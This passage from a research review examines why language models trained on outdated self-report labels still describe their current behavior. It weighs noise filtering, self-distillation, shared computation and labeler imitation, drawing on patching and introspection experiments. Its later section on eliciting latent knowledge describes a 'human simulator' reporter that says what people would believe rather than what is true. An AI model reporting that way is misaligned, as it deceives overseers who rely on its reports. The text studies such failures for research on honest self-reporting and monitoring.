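Multiplying out gives q(K − 1) > 1 − q, which simplifies to qK > 1, or

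q > 1/K

With two possible answers, more than half of the labels must be correct, as in the linear model. The correct share must exceed 10% with ten digits and 12.5% with the eight possible replies on the hint task.

Baygorrea and Gomes tested both sides of this limit. With 80% of the labels wrong, the correct 20% were twice the required share, and accuracy on new images reached 86.3%. When they drew every label at random from all ten digits, about 10% were correct by luck, which matched the limit, and accuracy stayed at chance. When they made every label wrong, accuracy fell to 0.5%, far below chance, because a label that is never right still carries information about which digit to avoid.

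The limit assumes unlimited examples. Near the limit, the true answer is only slightly more common than any wrong answer, and a real training set may not show the difference. On the hint task, Guo and colleagues found that reports stopped tracking the model's behavior once the share of true labels fell below about 0.7, far above the theoretical limit of 0.125.

### What the account predicts for self-reports

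If stale labels act like random noise, the model's reports should match the current model better than the original, as long as true labels are common enough. False labels scattered at random should do little harm until the model starts to memorize them. If training continues that long, the difference between how well the reports match the current model and the original should shrink.

Guo and colleagues found some evidence for the last prediction. In one experiment, they replaced a share of the labels with random false ones. At their usual learning rate, even a large share of false labels hardly reduced the accuracy of the reports, and they had to raise the learning rate fivefold to study the effect.

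Guo and colleagues also trained Qwen entirely on Llama's labels, only 53% of which fitted the original Qwen. The trained Qwen's reports matched its behavior 69% of the time, so they were right about Qwen more often than the labels were, which also supports this view. The match was still well below the 88% Qwen reached with its own labels, and Guo and colleagues suggest that Llama's labels acted as noise.

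The runs without the behavior penalty fit the account less well. At least about 54% of the labels were still true of the current model. If the other labels had been random errors among eight replies, the true reply would have been by far the most common label. But the reports matched the original model better than the current one.

Narrow adapters are also a problem for this account, because they eliminated the effect on Qwen3-8B. If noise filtering were the whole explanation, they should have made it easier for reports to match the current model. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) cites a 2024 finding by Kim and colleagues that methods such as LoRA generally resist label noise better than full fine-tuning, because a narrow adapter has less room to memorize.

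### Stale labels are not random

The weakest point of the account is its assumption about the errors. A stale label isn't a random slip, because it correctly describes an earlier version of the model, and so do all the other stale labels. They can therefore form a pattern of their own. (A weaker labeler's repeated mistakes raise the same difficulty.)

Baygorrea and Gomes found that a network learned wrong labels sooner when the errors followed a rule than when they were random. In some runs, they changed each chosen digit's label to the next digit, so that a 4 became a 5. With 40% of the labels changed this way, the network matched 21% of the wrong labels after one epoch, compared with 0.8% when the same number of errors were random. It gave the next digit almost as often for correctly labeled images, so it had partly learned the rule and had not yet memorized which images were mislabeled.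 When all the errors for a digit have the same wrong label, the correct label is the most common only if more than half of that digit's labels are correct, however many possible labels there are.

Stale labels can be even harder to filter out, because they may cluster. Suppose 140 of 1,000 training questions have stale labels. If these are scattered evenly, 86% of the labels are true on every topic, and the current behavior is the majority pattern everywhere. But if all 140 are among 200 law questions, because the model used to follow hints on legal topics and has stopped, then 70% of the labels on those questions are false, even though the overall share of true labels is still 86%. A network that learns the most common pattern will describe the old behavior on those questions. Drift without the penalty was similarly concentrated, affecting almost only answers to prompts with the hint. This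 may be why the reports in those runs followed the original model.

A more basic objection is that, apart from sampling errors, the original model's behavior agrees with every label, stale or not, while the current model's agrees with only some. A network that learned whatever pattern best fitted its labels would therefore describe the original model. Noise filtering can explain a preference for the current model only if the current behavior is easier to learn, so that the network learns it first even though it fits fewer labels. For handwritten digits, the true answer is easier to learn because it depends on the shape in the image. It is less clear why a model's current behavior should be easier to learn than its behavior a few thousand steps earlier, when the two are so similar.

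The borrowed labels make this gap clearer. Llama's labels described Llama consistently, so as descriptions of Llama they contained almost no noise to filter. Yet Qwen's reports matched Qwen's own behavior better than they matched Llama's. Qwen's own behavior must have been easier for it to learn, for some reason that did not come from the labels.

Guo and colleagues trained a fresh copy of Qwen to describe the already trained model, and the result leads to the same conclusion. The copy's labels could not become outdated during training, so if wrong labels were the only obstacle, it should have described the trained model at least as well as that model described itself. It scored about ten points lower, though perhaps partly because it was also describing itself.

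## Second view: the model is smoothing its own earlier outputs

The noise-filtering account doesn't explain why a model should find its current behavior easier to learn than the behavior recorded in its labels. Research on self-distillation suggests a reason. Some of the original model's answers follow from its general tendencies, and others are close calls. A model trained on a record of those answers can learn the tendencies, but it can't predict the close calls on new questions. If training also makes its behavior follow the tendencies more regularly, its reports and behavior will agree with each other more often than either agrees with the labels, even if the reports don't depend on the behavior.

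### Students that outperform identical teachers

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. A hard label gives only the teacher's answer, while a soft label gives the teacher's probability for every possible answer. The teacher is usually the larger model, but in self-distillation the two have the same architecture. Self-report training resembles self-distillation, with the original model as the teacher and the current model as the student.

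Training one model to imitate another predates modern neural networks. In 1996, Breiman and Shang trained single decision trees to imitate predictors made of many trees, and called the results born-again trees. *Born-Again Neural Networks* (Furlanello, Lipton and colleagues, 2018) applied the idea to a teacher and student network of identical design. The student started from new random weights and was trained on both the correct labels and the trained teacher's probabilities. The students made fewer errors than their teachers on images and in language modeling. Repeating the process with each student as the next teacher brought smaller and smaller gains.

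This was puzzling because the student receives no new information about the task. Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett (2020), in *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space*, explained it for the problem of fitting a curve to data under a penalty on complicated curves. The labels can be split into patterns, some broad and some made of fine detail. Each round of fitting multiplies a pattern by

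d / (d + c)

where c is the strength of the penalty and d is large for patterns that the penalty allows cheaply. With c held at 1, a broad pattern with d = 9 keeps 90% of its size in each round and a detailed one with d = 1 keeps half. After three rounds, 73% of the first remains and 12.5% of the second. A few rounds can therefore remove noise that the first model had fitted, but further rounds also wear away the real pattern, and eventually the curve collapses to zero.

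### How a student corrects its teacher

Das and Sanghavi (2023) proved in *Understanding Self-Distillation in the Presence of Label Noise* that a student can correct wrong labels its teacher has learned. They considered two equally common classes and flipped a share p of the labels in each, where p is less than one-half. A fixed network turns each example into a list of numbers called features, and the teacher and student are both simple classifiers trained on those features. The teacher learns from the partly flipped labels, and the student learns only from the teacher's soft labels. Both are trained with the same penalty on large weights.

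The proof assumes that the features of two examples have a similarity of zero if the examples come from different classes, and a similarity c between 0 and 1 if they come from the same class. The teacher's output for a training example therefore combines the example's own label with the pooled labels of its class. If c were 0, the output would depend only on the example's own label. The closer c is to 1, the less the teacher can treat a mislabeled example differently from the rest of its class.

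Let s be the weight penalty multiplied by the number of examples, and let r = (1 − c)/(4s). For r between 0.10 and 0.54, and with unlimited data, the theorem covers values of p between these limits:

lower limit = the larger of (1.08 − r)/2.08 and (1 + r)/3.7

upper limit = 1 − 0.51(1 + r)²/(1 + 2r)

Within this range, the student is right about 100% of examples and the teacher about 100(1 − p)%. For r = 0.3, the range runs from 0.375 to 0.461, so with 42% of labels flipped, the teacher scores 58% and the student 100%. With few enough flipped labels, the teacher makes no mistakes, so the student can't improve on it. When close to half the labels are flipped, the student repeats all the teacher's mistakes. The true range is somewhat wider than the theorem's because the proof uses cautious approximations.

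Jeong and Chung (2024), in *Understanding Self-Distillation and Partial Label Learning in Multi-Class Classification with Label Noise*, extended this to any number of classes and derived an approximate formula that makes the averaging visible. After t rounds of fitting, where t = 1 is the teacher and t = 2 the first student, the output for a training example is

aᵗ × (its own label) + (bᵗ − aᵗ) × (average label of its class) + (1 − bᵗ) × (equal probabilities)

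The numbers a and b depend on the similarities and the penalty, with a smaller than b and both below 1.

Take ten photographs of deer and ten of cats, and suppose four of each carry the other animal's label. Let a be 0.3 and b be 0.9. For a deer labeled "cat", the example's own label contributes nothing to "deer", and the class average contributes 0.6:

teacher: 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.41

student: 0.72 × 0.6 + 0.19 × 0.5 = 0.53

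| | Probability of "deer" for a deer labeled "cat" | Probability of "deer" for a deer labeled "deer" |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher (t = 1) | 0.41 | 0.71 |
| First student (t = 2) | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| After twenty rounds (t = 20) | 0.51 | 0.51 |

The teacher classifies the mislabeled deer as a cat, but the student classifies it correctly. The second round of fitting cuts the weight of the photograph's own label from 0.3 to 0.09, so the labels of the other deer outweigh it. The student is also less confident about the correctly labeled deer. By the twentieth round, the outputs hardly distinguish deer from cats.

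Both models train until their loss can fall no further, and the weight penalty keeps them from fitting every label. This correction therefore doesn't depend on stopping training in time, unlike the one from early learning.

Das and Sanghavi assume that, with enough data, a model is as accurate on new examples as on its training set. That assumption is doubtful here. In their model, a mislabeled deer differs from other deer only because of its own label. A new photograph has no label, so a teacher that pools the other deer should already classify it correctly. The theorem is more reliable as a claim about repairing training labels, but the Self and Orig scores come from held-out questions.

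Their experiments do show gains on new images. They trained only the last layer of an image network, and the students saw only the teacher's soft labels. On Caltech-256, which has 257 image classes, the student gained nothing over its teacher when all the labels were correct. It gained 2.5 percentage points with 10% of labels wrong and 8.5 with 50% wrong. Students also gained when the errors followed a pattern. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the student gained 2.1 points when half the labels were wrong at random and 4.2 when the wrong labels came from similar classes (a shark labeled as a ray, for example). The true class was still the most common label in both cases.

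### Hard labels and closer matches to self-report training

Self-report labels are hard labels, since each one is a single sentence. In *Prediction-Only Distillation in Linear and Logistic Regression*, Dang, Patil and Rinaldo (2026) studied a student that sees only a teacher's hard labels on new inputs, under Das and Sanghavi's assumptions about similarity. When the teacher's error rate is just below one-half, the student repeats the teacher's errors. Above one-half, the student's accuracy falls to 0%, because the wrong labels outnumber the right ones and determine the student's predictions even on examples the teacher had labeled correctly. Averaging therefore doesn't help if most labels on a topic are stale.

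Dang and colleagues also showed that for any error rate below one-half, some weighted combination of the teacher's and student's predictions gets every example right. The weight on the student may have to exceed 1, which extends the student's correction beyond what training produced. In their regression setting, they proved that finding the best weight requires a small set of correctly labeled examples, because the teacher's outputs alone aren't enough to determine it.

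A single label drawn from a nearly undecided model depends heavily on chance. If the model answers B with a probability of 0.55, one draw recorded as 1 or 0 has a standard deviation of about 0.5. *SGD-Based Knowledge Distillation with Bayesian Teachers* (2026) found that imperfect probabilities make better labels than single answers do, provided the error in the probabilities is smaller than the variance of a single draw. *The Effect of Optimal Self-Distillation in Noisy Gaussian Mixture Model* (2025), a theoretical study of linear classifiers, found that the best soft labels for training a student can be more extreme than the original model's predictions.

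### What smoothing could do to self-reports

In the notation of Guo and colleagues, each answer behind a label is a sample from the model's probabilities. Always taking the most probable letter would remove the randomness on the hint task, but when two letters are nearly equally probable, small details of wording can still decide which one is chosen. A model learning from other questions can't predict the effects of those details, so they are effectively random to it.

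The model can learn the typical answer, meaning the one its general tendencies would suggest. This might be the correct option on familiar topics and the hinted option on unfamiliar ones. It can't be a favorite letter, since the letter of the correct option changes from question to question.

Suppose that on a group of close questions, each with two plausible replies, a model's reports always predict the typical one. Let u be the share of these questions on which the original model's behavior fits that reply and v the share on which the current model's behavior does. If the two models' departures from the typical reply are independent, then

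Self − Orig = v − u

share of disagreements where the report matches the current model = v(1 − u) / [v(1 − u) + u(1 − v)]

With u at 0.55 and v at 0.80, the Self score on these questions is 25 points above the Orig score. Only the current model is typical on 0.80 × 0.45 = 36% of them, and only the original is typical on 0.20 × 0.55 = 11%. The reports therefore match the current model on 36/47 = 77% of the disagreements, compared with the 79% measured on Hint-MMLU. If a third of all the questions were this close, and behavior on the others didn't change, the overall gap would be about 8 points and the disagreement subset would be about 16% of the questions. The measured values were about 9.5 points and between 12% and 16%.

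These values of u and v were picked to fit, and no published figure shows how many of Qwen's answers are close calls. But the calculation shows that smoothing could produce nearly the whole result on hints even if the report used no information about the behavior. Smoothing is also consistent with each of the eight possible replies keeping roughly the share it had before training, because a model can become more predictable on every topic without changing its overall mix of replies.

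This account also fits the runs without the behavior penalty, which noise filtering did not easily explain. Reports that describe the original model's tendencies will match the current model better only if the current model's behavior moves toward those tendencies. Without the penalty, its behavior drifted away from them on prompts with hints, so v would have fallen below u and the Orig score would have been higher, as it was.

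This view can even explain the case where the labels came from Llama. If the typical answer is often the correct one, averaging Llama's labels could teach Qwen to predict correct answers. Those predictions would match Qwen's behavior better than they matched Llama's labels if Qwen gave the typical answer more regularly than Llama did.

The account lacks a clear reason for v to rise. If the reports become more regular and the behavior doesn't, v equals u and the disagreements split evenly. The behavior penalty does train the model on the original's full probabilities, which is ordinary self-distillation. But a born-again student starts from random weights and loses some of its teacher's quirks as it relearns the task. Qwen started as an exact copy of its teacher, with the penalty at zero, so the penalty could only resist changes that the report training caused. Perhaps learning to name single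 letters in the reports also made the ordinary answers more decisive, since they share the same weights, but Guo and colleagues did not measure this.

### A truth that can move

The correct label for a photograph of a deer is "deer" whatever the classifier outputs, so an odd label among ten similar photographs is probably a mistake, and averaging will tend to remove it. A self-report, however, is correct when it matches the model's own behavior. If a model answers B on nine similar questions and C on the tenth, the correct report for the tenth is C, and a report that averages over the group will be wrong. Smoothing removes the exceptions that a user might want to hear about, so it can produce accurate self-reports only to the extent that the behavior is regular.

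The behavior can also change to fit the report. A model that reports "would not change" can become right by no longer following the hint, whereas training on "cat" labels never turns a deer into a cat. So the theorems about self-distillation don't carry over directly. They show when a student recovers a fixed truth from noisy labels, but in self-report training the truth depends partly on the student's own behavior.

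### Separating smoothing from tracking

Researchers could test this view by sorting the disagreement subset by the original model's confidence, measured as the probability it gave its chosen letter with and without the hint. If the current model is smoothing, the disagreements should cluster where the original was undecided. Real tracking should also produce some clustering there, because training flips close calls most easily. The more informative cases are those where the original was nearly certain and the current model is nearly certain of something else. In those cases, reports that track behavior should give the new answer, while averaged reports should usually give the old one. Guo and colleagues did not publish this breakdown. Even 40 such questions would give a rough answer, since a hit rate of 79% would then have a margin of error of about 13 points.

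A firm change could still be a move from an unusual answer to the typical one, in which case an averaged report would still be accurate. An outside model that learns the new behavior from labels can be used to test this. If it predicts held-out answers as well as the trained model does, the general pattern is enough to explain the reports. If it does worse, the trained model must be using something that isn't in the pattern.

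The experiment with the fresh copy of Qwen comes closest to this test so far. The copy's shortfall of about ten points is evidence against smoothing, but weaker evidence because the copy was partly describing itself. If the new behavior had become much more typical, the copy should also have learned it more easily than the old behavior, but it didn't. Smoothing may still explain some of the disagreements, particularly on refusals, where each answer is sampled free text.

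## Third view: the report reuses the computation that produces the behavior

The fresh copy of Qwen may have fallen short because it couldn't use the computation behind the trained model's answers. Guo and colleagues favor the shared-computation account, in which the trained model could use it. The trained model would work out its answer as usual and put the result into the template sentence, so its reports would change with its answers.

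### The cheapest way to fit the labels

A report on the hint task has to name a letter, and the right letter depends on what Qwen has stored about law, chemistry and every other subject in MMLU. Training could use the roughly 12,600 labels to store this knowledge a second time, just for the reports. Connecting the reports to answers the model already computes would change the model much less, and would fit every label that is still true of the current model. Each training step lowers the loss in the most direct way available, so training may find this connection first.

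Reuse would explain why Qwen's reports matched Qwen even when all the labels came from Llama. Qwen's weights already contained the steps behind its own answers, but not those behind Llama's. Reuse would also explain the results of the runs without the behavior penalty. With the penalty, most labels stayed true, so reusing the current answer usually lowered the loss. Without it, reuse may have contradicted nearly half the labels, and the model could do better by learning a separate description of the original behavior.

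The hint comes at the end of the question, which makes reuse easier. Qwen processes text from left to right, so everything it computes before the hint is the same as it would be without one, and a report could draw on that computation. In the moral-judgment and refusal tasks, the cue is a system prompt at the start, where it can affect everything that follows. The account doesn't explain how the model would subtract the cue's influence.

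Reusing the computation requires little self-knowledge. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, discuss this as self-simulation, in which the model internally computes the response it would give and identifies the requested property from that response. A person asked "What would you say if someone asked you for the capital of France?" can do the same by thinking of Paris, without thinking about themselves.

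The failure of narrow adapters on Qwen3-8B fits poorly with the argument that only a small change is needed to connect the report to the computation that produces the behavior. If the change is that small, a narrow adapter should be able to make it.

### Copying a piece of one run into another

Guo and colleagues used activation patching to look for shared steps. A language model passes each token (a word or part of a word) through a stack of layers, 36 in Qwen3-8B. At every layer, each token has a list of numbers called an activation, which holds intermediate results. In activation patching, a researcher copies an activation from one run of the model into another and checks whether the output changes.

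*PatchLens* (2026), a project that adapts such techniques for non-experts, illustrates this with two prompts. A model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". In a third run, the researcher gives the model the Colosseum prompt again but replaces the activation at one layer and one token with the corresponding one from the Eiffel Tower run. If the output shifts toward "Paris", that activation was enough to carry the difference between the prompts. If it stays at "Rome", the difference lies elsewhere.

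Researchers often measure the shift in logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) recommends a measure that is close to linear in logits, because probabilities exaggerate effects near a threshold and hide them elsewhere. The choice of measure can change the findings. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) tested GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model, on recalling facts and found that the last token of a fact's subject looked far more important when measured in probabilities than in logits.

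Guo and colleagues used the normalized logit difference, or NLD. If the receiver is the run that gets the patch and the donor is the run that supplies it, then

NLD = (patched − receiver) / (donor − receiver)

Suppose the score is the logit of the donor's answer minus the logit of the receiver's answer. If it is −2 in the receiver, 4 in the donor and 1 after the patch, the NLD is 3/6 = 0.5, so the patch moved the output halfway to the donor's. An NLD of 0 means the patch had no effect, and an NLD of 1 means the receiver now gives the donor's output.

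### Answers and reports that move together

For the hint task, Guo and colleagues paired prompts that contained the same hint but led the model to different answers, so the correct reports differed too. They patched from questions where the hint changed the answer to questions where it didn't, and vice versa. A self-report prompt begins with the text of the ordinary prompt, so they could make the same patch twice, once while the model answered the question and once while it reported on its answer. For each layer and token, they compared the average effect on the answer with the average effect on the report.

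| Model | Correlation between the two effects | Share of variation in common |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with the behavior penalty | 0.89 | 79% |
| Trained without the penalty | 0.53 | 28% |
| Untrained | 0.20 | 4% |

The last column is the square of the correlation. In the model trained with the penalty, patches that changed the answer a lot usually changed the report a lot too. The link was much weaker in the model whose reports had followed the original's behavior. Noise filtering and smoothing don't predict this pattern, because under those accounts the model could produce its reports from a self-description that training built separately from its answers.

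A correlation across patching sites is much weaker evidence than a mapped circuit, meaning a traced path from the question through particular parts of the network to both outputs. The two runs are identical until the ordinary prompt ends, so patches on the question's words should affect any task that depends on the question, including translating it into French. The correlation may therefore show only that the two runs share the reading of the question, not the computation that answers it. Patching late layers, after the model has selected a letter, would better separate these possibilities. Disabling the steps that produce the answer and checking whether the reports fail would also help, because a patch that carries over the donor's answer shows only that an activation is sufficient, not that the model needs it.

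Some of the difference between the models is also to be expected from how accurate their reports are. If a model's reports match its answers, patching in material from another question should tend to move both toward that question's answer, however the model produces them. An untrained model's reports are mostly wrong, so a patch has little accurate content to carry over.

Some patches may only do damage. In the example above, a patch that scrambled the run and erased its preference would move the score from −2 to 0, for an NLD of 0.33, and it could do the same to the report. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) measured an effect of this kind. Its prompts said that an expert had endorsed a wrong option, which raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points in three models. Eftekharizadeh then copied internal states from the answering run into the run that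 explained the answer. These states moved the explanation by 0.194 on the study's scale when they came from a prompt with the original cue, and by 0.189 when the cue named a different option. Almost all of the effect therefore came from inserting activations from another run, regardless of the cue.

Those models had no self-report training, so the result isn't evidence against Guo and colleagues. It does suggest a control for their experiment, which is to patch from a different question that has the same answer and the same correct report. These patches should leave both outputs roughly unchanged. By Eftekharizadeh's standard, a claim that fails such a control is "not established" rather than false. General damage can't easily explain why the penalty raised the correlation from 0.53 to 0.89, since patches would damage both models.

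All three correlations concern the answer the model gives with the hint. When Guo and colleagues repeated the analysis with the answer it gives without the hint, the results differed in a way they could not explain. This difference matters because the letter in a report is the answer without the hint. If the shared steps mainly handle the response to the hint, they could explain how the model gets "would change" right in a report, but not how it produces the letter.

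### Shared weights without self-report labels

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, found signs of shared computation in models that received no self-report labels. They trained Qwen3-32B to make choices for 100 characters, such as which washing machine Gregor Samsa would pick. Each character had hidden weights on five attributes, such as price and noise, and the training examples showed only which option the character preferred. In separate conversations, they asked the model to state the weights.

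The model learned to choose long before it could describe its choices. At checkpoint 1,000, the weights implied by its choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the hidden ones, but its stated weights had a correlation of only 0.25 with those its choices implied. By checkpoint 3,000, these correlations had risen to 0.92 and 0.83, and the preferences had moved five or six layers earlier in the network. Atkinson and colleagues suspect that this move let the model's existing mechanisms for putting things into words use the preferences. An experiment with the 40-layer Qwen3-14B supports this idea, because the reports were markedly more accurate when the researchers trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers than when they trained later layers too.

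They then trained a small adapter for one new character at a time, on top of either the early or the late checkpoint, and kept 32 pairs in which both models chose well but only one reported accurately. They estimated how much each part of the adapter contributed to choices and to reports, then measured the similarity between the two patterns, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The similarity averaged 0.34 in the accurate models and 0.08 in the inaccurate ones. As a causal check, they switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task and tested the other. The accurate models needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts than the inaccurate ones to recover the same share of the adapter's effect. Because the similarity scores of the two groups overlapped, the method can distinguish groups of models but can't certify an individual model.

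This evidence is stronger than the patching correlation in one respect. A model can fill in the hint template by simulating its answer, but simulating a single choice between two washing machines doesn't reveal five weights. The accurate models must have used the stored preferences in some other way. Their adapters had a rank of only 8, so a narrow adapter doesn't always prevent the report and the behavior from sharing computation, at least in a larger model.

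A model's report doesn't always reuse the computation that produces its behavior, though. Qwen3-8B also learned to make the right choices, but its stated weights were negatively correlated with them, and Atkinson and colleagues don't know why. Guo and colleagues got accurate reports on newly learned behavior from the same model, but they had also trained it on self-report labels about other questions, which may have connected its reports to that computation.

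### Questions about nothing

To test reports on new behavior, Guo and colleagues invented exam questions, called Jabberwocky, that no model could have seen. One question is which label the "Lomar schema" assigns to a "sorvian crystal specimen", and its official answer is "Tilmare-zi". Like the MMLU questions, they have four options and can include a hint. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2025) had tried a version of this test with simpler synthetic tasks.

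Guo and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to report on MMLU questions, using the usual fixed labels, and at the same time to answer one set of Jabberwocky questions. They gave it no self-report labels for any Jabberwocky question and kept a second set of these questions out of training entirely. They graded the model's reports against its own behavior.

The model's reports were right on 90.5% of the Jabberwocky questions it had learned to answer and on 79.8% of the unseen ones. A second model, which had the same self-report training but never saw Jabberwocky, predicted the first model's behavior no better than chance.

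The first figure shows that the reports drew on what the model had just learned. The answer "Tilmare-zi" appears only in the added training data, so filtering or averaging the MMLU labels could not produce it. The model could still be following a simple rule of reporting whatever it has learned as the correct answer. That rule would fail on questions where the model knows the correct answer but gives a wrong one for some other reason.

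That shortcut can't work on the unseen questions because they have no correct answer to recall. Without a hint, the trained model spread its answers about evenly over the four letters, whereas the original model had favored C. If the trained model had picked a letter at random each time, its reports could have been right on at most about a quarter of the questions. It must therefore have had a fairly stable, arbitrary preference on each question, and its reports named that preference about four times in five. We would expect this result if the model reuses its answering steps to produce the report. A smoothed report would have no typical answer to fall back on, and there were no labels about these questions to filter.

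But half of each report was easy, because the model's answer with the hint was predictable. It had no other basis for choosing, so it nearly always deferred to the hint. Because the hints were random, they matched the model's own choice about 25% of the time and changed its answer about 75% of the time. To report whether a hint would change its answer, the model only had to work out which letter it would choose without the hint and compare that with the hinted letter. The test therefore provides little evidence about whether a model can tell which hints will sway it, which is what someone checking for undue influence would want to know.

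But finding the letter is not trivial. Given a few worked examples, the untrained model named the right letter only 23.8% of the time because it tended to repeat the hinted one. It was also poor at recognizing when the answer would stay the same. The trained model did well both on those cases and on cases where the answer would change, so it wasn't predicting a change every time.

The comparison with the model that never saw Jabberwocky is also limited, because that model had no chance to learn the new behavior. Its failure shows only that the behavior can't be guessed from the questions. Another model trained on the same invented questions and answers might have predicted the new letters fairly well.

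Only the content of the questions was new. The four options, the hint and the reply template all came from the task on which the model had learned to report. Its reports may match its new answers in this familiar format but fail to reflect a new tendency in open conversation. Such transfer can't be assumed, since Blandfort and Pawar found that training models on records of their own behavior helped only narrowly.

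### Mixing in ordinary training data

Developers rarely train a model on one task alone, and the other training may change its behavior in ways they didn't intend. Guo and colleagues imitated this by mixing self-report training with four kinds of ordinary data, none containing self-reports. The labels still described the original model, and the behavior penalty still applied to the task being reported on.

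For the hint task, they added either WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots, or a set of warm responses. They made the warm set by having a language model rewrite existing chatbot conversations to be more empathetic. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher had found that training on this kind of data can make models more sycophantic. For the refusal task, they added either FineWeb, a large collection of web pages, or a set of harmful requests paired with blunt refusals. Qwen3-8B usually refuses indirectly and at length, so the blunt refusals taught it a different style.

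All four mixtures moved the model's behavior away from that of both the original model and a model given only self-report training. In every case, the model's reports matched its own behavior better than the original's. They also described its behavior better than the reports of the model given only self-report training did. If the added data had changed only the answers, the two models' reports should have described that behavior about equally well.

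Noise filtering doesn't predict this improvement. The labels were the same with and without the added data, so a pattern learned from them should have been the same. Smoothing could explain the improvement only if each mixture pushed the behavior toward the original's general tendencies. That is possible for WildChat or FineWeb but less likely for data chosen to make a model more sycophantic.

The added data could also push answers and reports in the same direction through separate routes, without any reuse. Blunt refusals, for instance, might make the model both refuse more often and predict refusal more often, with no link between the two on a particular request. Reports could then follow the overall shift in behavior but miss which individual cases had changed. Total scores can't distinguish this from reports that track individual cases. A better test would use only requests where the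 change went against the overall trend, such as those the model began to accept while refusing more in general.

The model without the added data is also a weak baseline. It had learned to report on its own behavior, which differs slightly from the changed model's, and it had no information about the new training. A model trained directly on labels from the changed behavior would have been a stronger baseline.

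Guo and colleagues think this could help with monitoring, because a model that keeps its reports up to date could reveal unintended changes during training without new labels. To check whether the training reduced general ability, they evaluated two of the four mixtures on standard benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Original Qwen3-8B | Hints + WildChat | Refusals + FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 55.5% | 57.8% | 55.8% |
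| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 57.1% | 57.4% | 56.8% |
| Winogrande (working out what a pronoun refers to) | 68.1% | 71.4% | 72.2% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 73.0% | 72.3% | 72.7% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 54.5% | 54.8% | 47.8% |
| GSM8K (school math problems, strict scoring) | 87.3% | 85.6% | 82.6% |

Training on the mixture with WildChat did little harm, and both models improved on Winogrande. The model trained on the mixture with FineWeb lost 6.7 points on TruthfulQA and 4.6 on GSM8K, which are substantial losses for a model that gained only the ability to report on its refusals. The comparison includes no model trained on FineWeb alone, so the losses could come from the web text, the self-report training or the combination.

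## Fourth view: the model learns what its labeler would say

Noise filtering, smoothing and shared computation would all make a model's reports more accurate than its labels. The imitation account predicts the opposite, because training rewards a model for reproducing its labels. A model that fits them well enough has learned to predict what its labeler would say, including the labeler's mistakes.

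This follows from the cross-entropy loss. With unlimited questions, the loss is lowest when the model gives each reply the same probability that the labeler does. If the labeler errs at random, the true reply usually remains the most probable. If the errors follow a rule that the model can learn, the loss is lowest when the model gives the false reply wherever the rule applies, and further training moves the model closer to doing so.

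The main result of Guo and colleagues counts against this view. Their labels recorded the original model's behavior, so if the model had learned to imitate its labeler, its reports should have matched the original model's behavior at least as well as its own current behavior. In the main runs with the behavior penalty, the reports matched the current model better. Runs without the penalty, with narrow adapters or at the lowest learning rate did not show this. But stale labels like these may be unusually hard to imitate, and other false labels are much easier.

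### Two reporters with the same loss

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, used a thought experiment about a diamond in a vault to describe the problem. An AI model, the predictor, receives camera footage and a planned series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. One plan might keep the diamond safe, while another might let a thief take it and leave a picture of it in front of the camera. To predict the footage reliably, the predictor has to work out which of these will happen, even if both look the same on camera.

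The researchers then imagine adding a reporter, a second output that shares the predictor's computation and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People supply the training answers for scenes simple enough to judge with confidence. Two different kinds of reporter would fit those answers. A "direct translator" finds the diamond in the predictor's internal picture of the room and reports its location. A "human simulator" works out what a person would conclude from the footage and answers with that.

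People are right about the training scenes, so both reporters give the same answers and have the same loss. They differ only in scenes where the footage would fool a person. If people instead made a consistent mistake in the training answers, only the human simulator would reproduce it, so it would have the lower loss.

Self-report training could also produce either a truthful reporter, which draws on the computation behind the model's behavior, as in the shared-computation account, or an imitating reporter, which predicts what the labeler would write about the prompt. True labels alone can't separate the two if the labeler's method gives the right answer on every training question.

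When two reporters fit the training data equally well, training may favor the simpler one. Christiano and colleagues first considered why the truthful reporter might be simpler. They imagined that the predictor and the person both reason with a Bayes net, a network of linked facts in which evidence about one fact changes the probability of others. The human simulator has to contain the person's whole network, while the direct translator needs only a dictionary from the predictor's concepts to the person's.

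This can reverse as the predictor gets larger, so that imitating the person becomes simpler than translating. The person's network stays the same size, but the dictionary that translates the predictor's representation into the person's terms may grow. If the predictor represents a room as atoms, for example, answering "How many people are in the room?" takes a long calculation.

Christiano and colleagues were more hopeful about favoring the faster reporter. The direct translator can reuse the predictor's conclusions, while the human simulator has to analyze the scene again. But this advantage disappears if the training questions are easy enough for the human simulator to answer with little computation.

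On the hint task, translation should be short because the model already computes the letter it has to report. Imitation takes a lot of computation if the labeler weighs each case carefully, and almost none if the labeler always writes the same sentence.

Rewarding reports that vary would not necessarily prevent the second kind of imitation. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a follow-up to the vault report, gives a counterexample. The reporter could use the predictor's internal state as a source of randomness to choose among stories that a person would find plausible. Its answers would then vary without becoming more accurate.

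These are worst cases, designed to find any way a training method could fail. They show that a low loss can't guarantee a truthful reporter, but not how often training produces an imitator.

### Equal error rates, different results

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested imitation on ordinary tasks. At OpenAI, they trained large models from the GPT-4 family on answers produced by much smaller ones. To measure how far the large model (the student) improved on the small one (the supervisor), they calculated the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

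PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

The ceiling is the student's accuracy after training on correct labels. If the supervisor scores 60%, the ceiling is 90% and the student scores 75%, the PGR is 0.5. On 22 language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model.

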